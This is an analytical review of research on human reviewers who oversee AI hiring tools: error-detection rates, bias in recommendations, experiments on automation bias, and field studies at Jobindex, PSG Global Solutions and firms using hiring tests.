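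Feedback on outcomes should help as well, but ordinary hiring provides it very unevenly. A discovers the 35 mistaken reversals when weak candidates turn up for interview, but never finds out about the 30 qualified applicants A missed. Because the only errors A sees are mistaken overrides, A may learn to override less.

One way to correct this is to interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. Reviewer B's random picks are a poor way to correct decisions, but they are useful for estimating how many are wrong. Five of B's 75 picks were qualified, which suggests that about 7% of the AI's rejections are wrong, although with so small a sample the true figure could be from about 2% to 15%.

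To test a reviewer, an employer needs files for which it already knows the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast such tests with checklists in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists. A test would measure whether overseers detect a system's errors and override them correctly while monitoring it for a set period. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear result.

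The insurer could mix 20 rejections known to be wrong into A's normal work, along with some known to be right, to measure how often A reverses correct decisions. If A caught eight of the 20, the best estimate of A's catch rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 100 wrong rejections and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%. The planted files also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, or the test will measure how well A spots planted files rather than real mistakes.

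### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the vendor improves the AI so that only five of 750 rejections are wrong. At the same rates as before, A recovers two wrongly rejected people and reverses about 37 correct rejections. Only about one override in 20 is now correct, compared with more than one in three before, although A is just as skilled. A manager who saw these results would probably tell A to stop overriding the AI.

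A reviewer who adjusted sensibly to the odds would intervene less anyway. If 700 rejections are right and 50 are wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer should reverse a rejection only when the evidence is at least 14 times as likely to come from a wrong rejection as from a right one. A reviewer with A's sensitivity would then reverse about nine files, six of them correctly, and leave 44 qualified applicants rejected. If only five of the 750 rejections are wrong, the required ratio rises to 149, and the reviewer would almost never reverse anything. So a reviewer who accepts nearly every output may be attentive and reasonable but still of little use to applicants the system wrongly rejected.

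The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A's original behaviour makes sense if turning away a qualified applicant is nearly four times as bad as interviewing an unqualified one. Employers rarely state such a ratio, so reviewers have to guess it from what their managers praise and criticise.

Attention is a separate problem because, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that reviewers who approve each case begin to rubber-stamp as volume grows, while those who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time. It recommends varying the kind of oversight with the stakes and reserving individual approval for cases such as those involving vulnerable people.

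It is also hard to notice that a system has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used a decision aid that started at 75% or 90% reliability and sometimes lost 5% or 10% without any alert. Drops this small are hard to distinguish from chance. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes ten errors per hundred cases on average, but by chance it will make 15 or more in about 7% of sets of 100 cases. Someone who sees 15 errors therefore can't be sure that anything has changed, and real reviewers don't see all the errors.

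*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make an independent assessment did not improve their oversight. It suggests that hospitals and software makers may be better able to find malfunctions at scale using monitoring tools. The same reasoning applies to hiring. If 50 recruiters at different companies each see one CV scrambled because of its two-column layout, none has much reason to suspect a pattern, but the vendor could see all 50.

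### Unfair outputs need a standard

So far, a wrong rejection has meant rejecting a qualified applicant. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the analysis to unfair outputs, which first requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the 200 qualified applicants are 100 women and 100 men, and the AI wrongly rejects 35 of the women and 15 of the men. Reviewer A reverses 40% of the wrong rejections in each group, so 14 more women and six more men advance. The share of qualified applicants who advance rises from 65% to 79% for women and from 85% to 91% for men, which narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to 12.

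A has treated every file alike, which is fair by one common standard, but the process is still unfair by a standard that requires equal chances for equally qualified women and men. Two equally perceptive reviewers may disagree about the same rejection if they apply different standards, and measuring d′ cannot show which standard is right.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems without fixing them.

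The argument is that a promise of human oversight reassures officials who have doubts about a system, so they adopt one they might otherwise have rejected or sent back for improvement. The reviewer then fails to catch its errors. When someone suffers harm, the vendor can say its product only gave advice, and the agency can say a member of staff made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

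In the example, 30 qualified applicants remain rejected after A's review. The AI made those mistakes, but A approved them. A had three minutes per file and no say in whether the insurer bought the software. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers handle many cases on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, warns that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

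Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to some employment rules. Under Article 22 of the GDPR and California's regulations, human involvement can remove applicants' special protections, so a reviewer who misses errors can leave applicants worse off than they would be with no reviewer. The argument is weaker in Colorado, where applicants usually keep the protections even when a human is involved.

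Experiments on courts support the idea that a human presence can legitimise an automated process. In a study whose abstract appears in HKU Law (2026), 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They considered a purely algorithmic decision less fair than a human one, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, human review only partly closed the gap. The researchers compared thorough with brief reviews (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*). The paper warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look acceptable. But the participants were judging courts from the outside, and a rejected applicant may care more about how long the recruiter spent on the file. The experiments also did not test whether organisations buy worse software because a person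 will review its output.

According to Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), one aim of human oversight in the proposal for the AI Act is to make people trust AI. If the reviewer is ineffective, that trust is misplaced.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than remove the human and let the algorithm decide. He also wants the public to review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the system. Private employers have no equivalent of public approval. A German works council that can withhold its agreement to new software comes closest, but it does not represent applicants.

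### Why defenders would keep the reviewer

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) accepts much of the criticism and blames poor design. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the strengths of both would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide what the human is there to do and regulate the whole system of person and machine. For the insurer, this would mean rules on workload and feedback as well as on the recruiter's authority.

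Sterz and colleagues point to cases where human operators caught an automated system's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), cited by Gaube and colleagues, studied a child-welfare hotline where a fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information about the family besides the score, and the detection model predicts that reviewers succeed under this condition. This one case shows that effective review is possible, but not that it is common.

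Sterz and colleagues also describe an irony in asking people to oversee systems that organisations adopted to overcome human imperfection. But a reviewer can improve the result without being better than the system, as long as the two make different mistakes. Across all 1,000 applicants, the AI advances 75% of the qualified and 12.5% of the rest, for a d′ of about 1.8. A's corrections raise the number of qualified applicants who advance to 170 of 200 and d′ for the whole process to about 2.0, while B's lower d′ to about 1.6.

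The improvement from A is smaller than it looks, because the insurer could get some of it by lowering the AI's cut-off score. A's overrides bring the number of people advanced to 305. If the insurer lowered the cut-off to advance the same number, about 163 of them would be qualified, on the same bell-curve assumption. A's 37.5 hours therefore yield about seven more qualified people than lowering the cut-off would. Those seven may be well worth the time if they have foreign qualifications that the software can't read. A fair test of oversight should make this comparison as well as count the errors that reviewers correct.

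Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, acknowledge that human overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but still consider human oversight preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. They add that a person can bear responsibility, which software cannot, and can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy, as when a teacher learns that a struggling pupil has to care for siblings. AlgoSoc lists other roles for the human, including giving reasons for decisions and slowing a system down in useful ways. Removing reviewers because they catch few errors would also remove these functions.

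Green and his critics disagree partly because they compare oversight with different alternatives. If the insurer will use the AI anyway, A is better than no reviewer, since 20 more qualified applicants get through. If A's presence persuaded the insurer to buy a poor system, the right comparison is with a better system or no system.

### Which premises are empirical

Much of this dispute depends on facts. Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reverse at normal workloads. They can also test whether more time or better information raises reviewers' sensitivity or only changes their threshold, and whether reviewers make different mistakes from the software. It is harder to find out whether a promise of oversight leads employers to buy systems they would otherwise refuse, because that requires evidence about purchasing decisions. Testing the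 claim that blame falls on reviewers requires records of whom employers discipline and whom claimants sue. The defenders' claim that removing the human removes a check also depends on facts, because an employer might replace individual review with better statistical monitoring or with nothing.

Evidence cannot settle how many needless interviews are worth holding to recover one wrongly rejected applicant, which standard of fairness should apply, or whether a person facing dismissal is owed a hearing by another person.

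## Experiments on people who review AI hiring advice

In an experiment, researchers choose the AI's mistakes, so they know which recommendations a reviewer should have rejected. Employers almost never know this. Researchers can also find out whether the advice changed the decision by giving it to some reviewers and not to others.

### Recommendations with a racial bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, rather than through HR departments. For each job, a participant read five CVs and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the applicants were men whose work histories an earlier group of volunteers had rated as similar in quality. Two of these men were White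 and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Choosing three of the other four meant favouring one racial group by two to one.

Participants first screened one set of applicants without advice, then three more sets with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs. The extremely biased recommendations included everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White applicants.

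| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Favour White applicants about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Favour non-White applicants about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Always favour non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the bias almost exactly when it was moderate and followed it slightly less closely, by 9 to 15 percentage points, when it was extreme.

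A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, the probability of preferring White applicants for a high-status job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI always favoured non-White applicants. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, an extreme bias shifted preferences by an average of only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. This exploratory analysis suggests that people may be able to resist a bias they recognise but still miss an unfamiliar one.

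Because the applicants were equally qualified, participants who followed the AI did not pass over a better one. Someone who thinks the software is probably sound can reasonably let it settle a tie. Each participant also saw the extreme bias on only one screen, and the researchers had told them the study was about efficiency and whether AI recommendations resembled human ones. Nobody asked them to look for discrimination, which the overseer of a high-risk system should do. The experiment is good evidence that unprepared reviewers remove almost none of the AI's bias, but it did not test whether they would reject a better applicant on the AI's recommendation.

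### Discriminatory advice to HR and banking professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used applicants who did differ. They recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking.

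The researchers first paid 528 members of the public to spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each HR professional then saw 12 pairs of these people, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and chose which of each pair to hire for the adding task. The professional's pay depended on how many sums one of the chosen people had solved, and averaged about €6. The bankers chose whom to lend to in a similar game about repaying money.

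About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told each AI group which kind it had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory generic AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. Italian applicants were also at a disadvantage under the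 generic AI.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The results support that, since women did worse when a human reviewed the generic AI's recommendations than when a human decided without AI. But the professionals gave those recommendations so little weight that their choices were probably much less biased than the AI's. They gave the fair AI's recommendations just as little weight, so they were not correcting for discrimination specifically.

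The payment scheme also gave the professionals a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. The generic AI predicted performance in the adding task more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85%), although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people. Following either AI every time would have earned most professionals more than their own judgement did. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' example has a similar incentive, because the manager's performance measures leave out discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

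### Wrong advice in favour of a weaker applicant

An older French experiment tested whether recruiters would rank a worse applicant first. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022), 694 professionals who screen applicants saw an advertisement for an HR manager and two CVs, one that matched the advertisement and one that was significantly less suitable. Some participants received no advice. The others received a correct or incorrect recommendation, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm supposedly built by a start-up.

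Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the weaker applicant first, compared with 40% after wrong advice from the agency head and 55.4% after wrong advice from the algorithm. Yet participants said they trusted the human's recommendation more than the algorithm's. Recruiters' stated trust in a tool is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them.

On a ten-point scale, participants without advice rated the suitable applicant about half a point above the weaker one. Correct advice from the algorithm widened that gap by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be due to chance. Wrong advice shifted the ratings by about three-quarters of a point in the other direction, so participants rated the weaker applicant higher.

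Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux caution that this may not be automation bias. Participants might have assumed that the algorithm had detected something they had missed, which would be reasonable if nobody had told them how reliable it was. More than a third of the group without advice also chose the weaker applicant, so either the difference between the CVs was not obvious or many people read them quickly.

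The same researchers ran a follow-up study with 746 professionals, who could receive advice from a human and an algorithm at once, and the two sometimes disagreed. In *Recruiters' Behaviors Faced with Dual (AI and human) Recommendations in Personnel Selection* (Lacroux and Martin Lacroux, 2023), they report that participants again complied more with the algorithm but said they trusted the human more. The American results fit this pattern, since participants who thought little of the AI's advice still moved towards it.

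### Whether better AI makes recruiters less attentive

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a simple model in which reading an application closely takes effort, so a rational recruiter does it only when the AI leaves enough doubt. For example, suppose the effort is worthwhile only if the applicant's chance of being suitable is between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI produces more recommendations outside that range, so the recruiter reads fewer applications closely and misses the AI's errors in the others. Up to a point, a better AI could therefore lead to worse decisions.

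To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They judged 44 applications for a software job solely on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each person was at maths. One group worked without AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The table gives average results for the other 32, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

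| Tool | Tool's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI were about two points more accurate than those without AI, though that gain could be chance. They were one point less accurate than recruiters with the weaker AI, a difference that could very easily be chance (p = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's other measure, which also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the weaker AI scored higher, but the result is borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.06). Popular accounts go further than these results. For example, Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI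 at all" (quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

The evidence on attention is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. But recruiters with the better AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, so the gap is better explained by the weaker tool making people more careful than by the better one making them less attentive.

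The recruiters would also have been more accurate if they had always followed the better AI. It was right 85% of the time and they were right 74% of the time, so on balance their overrides lowered accuracy. With the weaker AI, they spent 30 seconds on each application and were about as accurate as the tool alone. The task suited software unusually well, because engineers had built both tools from the same survey data and the recruiters could not phone applicants or ask for more information. Even so, an employer who wants to know whether reviewers improve decisions would need to compare them with the AI alone as well as with reviewers who have no AI.

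Experience did not consistently help reviewers. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, perfect predictions raised accuracy by 11 points among recruiters with considerable HR experience and by 17 points among the rest, apparently because experienced recruiters overruled the tool more. But they benefited more from the weaker AI. In the French experiment, recruiters with more expertise were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice. Wilson and colleagues found no clear effect of hiring experience.

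### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Wilson and colleagues describe people who copy the AI, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would improve the decision. The same reviewer can do both, because someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones will accept some of the bad and override some of the good. In signal detection theory, such a reviewer lacks sensitivity.

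How far reviewers follow the AI probably depends on what other grounds they have for choosing between applicants. The American volunteers had four equally good applicants and only the recommendation to distinguish them. The Italian and German professionals had six facts about each person, and the researchers had asked them beforehand which facts mattered to them. If this explanation is right, a CV ranker will have the most influence in the middle of the list, where applicants are hard to tell apart and where employers often put the cut-off. Neither experiment varied how similar the applicants were, so this explanation remains a guess.

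### What might improve reviewers

Vendors often offer explanations as the remedy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both AIs showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so professionals using the generic AI could see when it had raised a man's grade because he was a man. They still followed it no less than professionals followed the fair AI. Everyone with an AI saw the explanations, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without the explanations.

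According to Wilson and colleagues' literature review, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI in some other studies, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation, and one study found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. It recommends experiments that compare people working alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence in the application. A recruiter can check the CV if the AI cites a missing end date, but has nothing to check if it cites only "limited career stability", even though that sounds more like a professional judgement.

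The evidence on warnings has much the same problem. The Joint Research Centre's researchers told professionals with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the others that their AI avoided this. Both groups relied on their AI to the same extent. If the warning had a strong effect, the groups would probably have differed, unless the professionals would otherwise have preferred the generic AI. The warning also competed with a payment scheme that rewarded accurate predictions and did not penalize discrimination.

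Telling reviewers how often a tool is wrong may be more useful. Dell'Acqua's recruiters looked much longer at each application when they knew that a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. But their tool was also worse, and they had discovered some of its errors during practice, so being told the error rate may not have caused the change by itself. An employer could test this cheaply by giving two groups of recruiters the same tool and telling only one group its error rate.

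In the same experiment, recruiters learned after each of their first 12 decisions whether they had been right. Dell'Acqua reports that those with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, but every group had this practice with feedback, so how much it contributed is unknown. Employers get little feedback on the applicants they reject, so they would have to build such practice from past cases with a known answer.

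These experiments provide little evidence on the remedy for anchoring, which is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. The French professionals received the recommendation together with the CVs, so their results show only what happens without this safeguard. The professionals in Italy and Germany stated in advance which characteristics they valued and then saw a summary of their answers, which is a weaker measure than deciding first. They then followed the AI very little, but every group, with or without AI, had taken this step, so its effect cannot be isolated. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested an independent assessment with physicians and found no improvement in oversight. Recruiters may differ from physicians, but that result is a reason to try the measure on a small scale before relying on it.

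Wilson and colleagues tested whether taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, affects how people screen job applicants. Everyone took the test, some before screening and some afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. For example, they chose Black applicants for high-status jobs about 13% more often.

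This is a promising result for a five-minute exercise, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Task order significantly affected how differently people treated high- and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They also did not report that the exercise changed how closely people followed the AI. The exercise may have made participants think about race in general, which would help with an AI that favors stereotypical choices but not necessarily with one that has the opposite bias. Participants also took the test immediately before the screening task, whereas an employer's annual bias course might come months earlier.

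Teaching reviewers to recognise a biased tool would address the problem more directly. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 participants chose between applicants with German and Turkish backgrounds. Participants relied less on the AI when they noticed that it was biased. Recruiters who see too few cases to notice bias themselves would need a technician to give them figures on whom the tool recommends.

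Employers can also give reviewers better material to judge, such as interviews in addition to CVs. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed a final interview with the employers' interviewers about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from CVs. The experiments didn't test whether anyone caught the AI's errors, but the gain is large compared with those from the other measures.

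### Biases that reviewers bring themselves

Decisions made without AI are not a neutral standard, because reviewers have their own biases. When Joint Research Centre researchers asked professionals which applicants they preferred, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced whom the professionals chose, even though their pay depended only on how the applicants performed.

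The fair AI removed the overall tendency to favour women but did not reduce bias by nationality. Individual professionals acted on their own preferences, such as a preference for men, as much with either AI as without one, so an applicant's chances still depended partly on who reviewed the application.

Because the professionals followed both AIs equally, the choice of AI determined which way the results leaned. This gives employers a reason to test and correct a tool before recruiters use it, though it doesn't mean they should do without a reviewer.

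The American volunteers showed no significant racial preference when they worked without AI, so balanced recommendations had little bias to correct. Recruiters at work may show such a preference. Many of the CVs made the applicant's race obvious, for example by listing membership of a Black student association, and this could have made the volunteers more careful than an unfamiliar surname would.

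In a field experiment with real applicants, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments that it did not find in the AI's. The AI also predicted applicants' later success in finding work substantially better than the recruiters did, though this measure isn't free of bias either, because finding work depends on what other employers think of the applicant. Recruiters can also be fairer than the AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters' shortlists at the Danish job site Jobindex were more balanced by gender than the AI's.

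### How far the results apply to real hiring

These experiments randomly assigned professionals to see the algorithm's wrong advice or none. The two groups did not differ systematically, so the advice must have caused most of the 20-point rise in wrong choices. This is harder to establish from company records, because recruiters who accept nearly every recommendation may have reached the same conclusions on their own.

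Researchers simplify the job so that the hiring decision has a known right answer. Mathematical ability and speed at adding numbers are easy to measure, but few employers hire on either alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what the unbiased result would have been in matters such as fairness in hiring. It argues that this makes it hard to tell whether automation bias influenced a decision, and that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove that it did.

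Another weakness is that participants had little at stake, though this is less true of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who believed they were screening applicants for a large organisation and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The volunteers in the American study received a flat $8.65 and knew they were taking part in research. None of the participants had to explain a bad hire to a manager or a rejection to a court. Real responsibility might make reviewers read more carefully, or it might make them follow the software's recommendation to avoid blame.

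The sessions were also much too short to show how habits develop. The French professionals compared one pair of applicants, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 12 seconds longer per application than those without AI in the first half of the main task, but only about 8 seconds longer in the second half. Their accuracy did not fall, so they may just have become quicker. But if the extra care was wearing off, that would matter a great deal over a year.

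The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than an employer would accept from a working product. The weaker AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, and of the French professionals who received advice, about half received wrong advice. Rare errors are harder to catch, so recruiters who use a good tool every day may do worse than these participants. But recruiters know the job, can contact applicants and may have more than a minute for each CV. An employer therefore can't use the 55% from France or the 90% from the United States as an estimate for its own recruiters, and would have to test them with its own tool.

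## Studies of recruiters and managers using AI at work

Some employers have let researchers follow real vacancies, where a recruiter's choice determines who hears about a job or gets one. These studies cover months of ordinary work rather than an hour-long experiment. But the researchers don't plant mistakes in the AI's output, so they usually can't tell which decisions were wrong. Instead, they measure outcomes such as the balance between women and men or how long new employees stay.

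### Recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also finds candidates for employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates. They can pick people from the list and add others through their own searches, or skip the list and search from scratch. Either way, they are responsible for the final selection.

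*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 of these and skipped it for 21,695. The study divides the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. The table gives this ratio as the number of women who would be contacted for every 100 men if the database held equal numbers of each. The figure for the AI alone is what the result would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates for each vacancy, in the same number as the recruiter contacted.

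| Who chose the candidates | Women per 100 men |
|---|---|
| AI alone, all vacancies | 70 |
| Recruiter alone, list skipped | 81 |
| Recruiter and AI together, list used | 85 |
| – chosen from the AI's list | 79 |
| – found in the recruiter's own later searches | 88 |

The paper concludes that the combination is fairest and that looking at the AI's list first improves the recruiter's later searches. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, partly according to industry and difficulty. A rough calculation from the paper's averages gives about 71 women per 100 men among the AI's own top candidates for vacancies where recruiters used the list, and 68 where they didn't. The two groups of vacancies therefore differed by about three points before recruiters did anything, and the final difference is only four points. The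 paper also reports the final difference as 0.063 on its own scale, but its averages, 0.854 and 0.813, are 0.041 apart.

The evidence that recruiters corrected the AI's list is stronger, because it compares candidates within the same vacancies. Contacting the AI's top candidates would have produced 71 women per 100 men, whereas the people recruiters picked from the list included 79 women per 100 men. The ratio rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 65 among the candidates they saw on the list to 74 among those whose CVs they opened and 79 among those they contacted. The search results hide names, photos and gender, so recruiters could not simply count women. They may have judged experience differently from the AI, or picked up clues to gender in the CVs. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

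This differs sharply from the American experiment in which volunteers copied a biased AI almost exactly. One likely reason is that the Jobindex recruiters could also search for candidates themselves. A recruiter who can only approve or reject the names on a shortlist can remove people the AI wrongly included, but can't find anyone it wrongly left out. At Jobindex, the recruiters' own searches produced the most balanced group of all. An employer that wants its reviewers to correct a ranking should therefore let them search the whole pool and give them time to do it. Time may matter a lot. The paper suggests that the balance varied so much from month to month partly because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, but it did not test this.

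Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. This suggests that the shared search tools and procedures matter more than who uses them, and that an employer would gain little by looking for unusually fair-minded reviewers. The balance also improved over the 27 months when recruiters used the list, which the paper attributes to recruiters learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top recommendations became more balanced too, even though Jobindex never retrained it, so a change in who was in the database may explain part of the improvement.

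The overall figures hide large differences between occupations. Relative to the CVs available in each field, recruiters contacted 37 women per 100 men in telecommunications and 319 in hairdressing and personal care. In childcare, where women make up 64% of the CVs, recruiters were still more likely to contact men. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit that found a similar pattern in a partly automated public employment service. Across about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies, there was parity overall but there were disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics. A technician who monitors one fairness figure for the whole company would miss these differences.

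A balanced selection is also not necessarily a good one. Jobindex knows whether the people it contacted replied, but not who was eventually hired, and the replies don't show whether candidates were suitable. About 15% replied positively. Vacancies with a better gender balance did not get fewer positive replies, so there is no sign that better balance made candidates less interested.

### AI interviews with a human decision

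AI can also collect the evidence that a person then judges. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

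Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer did better. Out of every 1,000, 97 received an offer and 54 were still in the job a month after starting, compared with 87 and 46 out of every 1,000 assigned to a human interviewer. The share of offers that led to at least a month's work rose slightly, from 53% to 56%, when it should have fallen if recruiters had merely become more lenient. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did, and 61% had expected its interviews to be worse.

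After each interview, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the results of a standardised test, scored the interview and decided whether to make an offer. The AI did not recommend anyone, so the recruiter had no suggested answer to anchor on. But the AI conducted the interview, following the same guide as the human interviewers and choosing its own follow-up questions, so a recruiter could not learn anything the AI had failed to ask about. Before the interview, an algorithm scored how much detail online applicants had given and screened out those below a threshold. The promise that a human would decide was therefore true only for applicants who reached an interview.

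Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores than their own but relied on them less. Among people who applied in person, an interview that was one standard deviation better raised the chance of an offer by 9 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted it and by about 4 when the AI had. After adjustment for differences between applicants, recruiters and vacancies, the increases were 10 and 7 points. Recruiters put more weight on the language test instead.

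This may reflect healthy caution about AI, but recruiters may also trust any interview less when they weren't part of it. Those who reviewed a human interview had always conducted it themselves. To separate the two explanations, the company would have needed some recruiters to review interviews conducted by their colleagues.

A human decided in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether human review led to better decisions than software alone would have made. It does show that a company can automate a large part of the process and still leave the decision to a recruiter who has the full evidence. However, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones. An employer that bought the tool to save recruiters' time would be under pressure to shorten that review.

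### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Neither of these studies shows whether people choose better when they overrule a system, but an older one comes closer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating and were encouraged to use it, but could hire whomever they preferred.

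People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. To compare managers who had different pools of applicants, they divided each manager's exceptions by the maximum number that manager could have made. On average, this rate was 22%. They reasoned that a manager might make an exception because of something the test had missed, such as an impressive interview, or because of bias or a mistake. If managers made exceptions only because they had better information than the test, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

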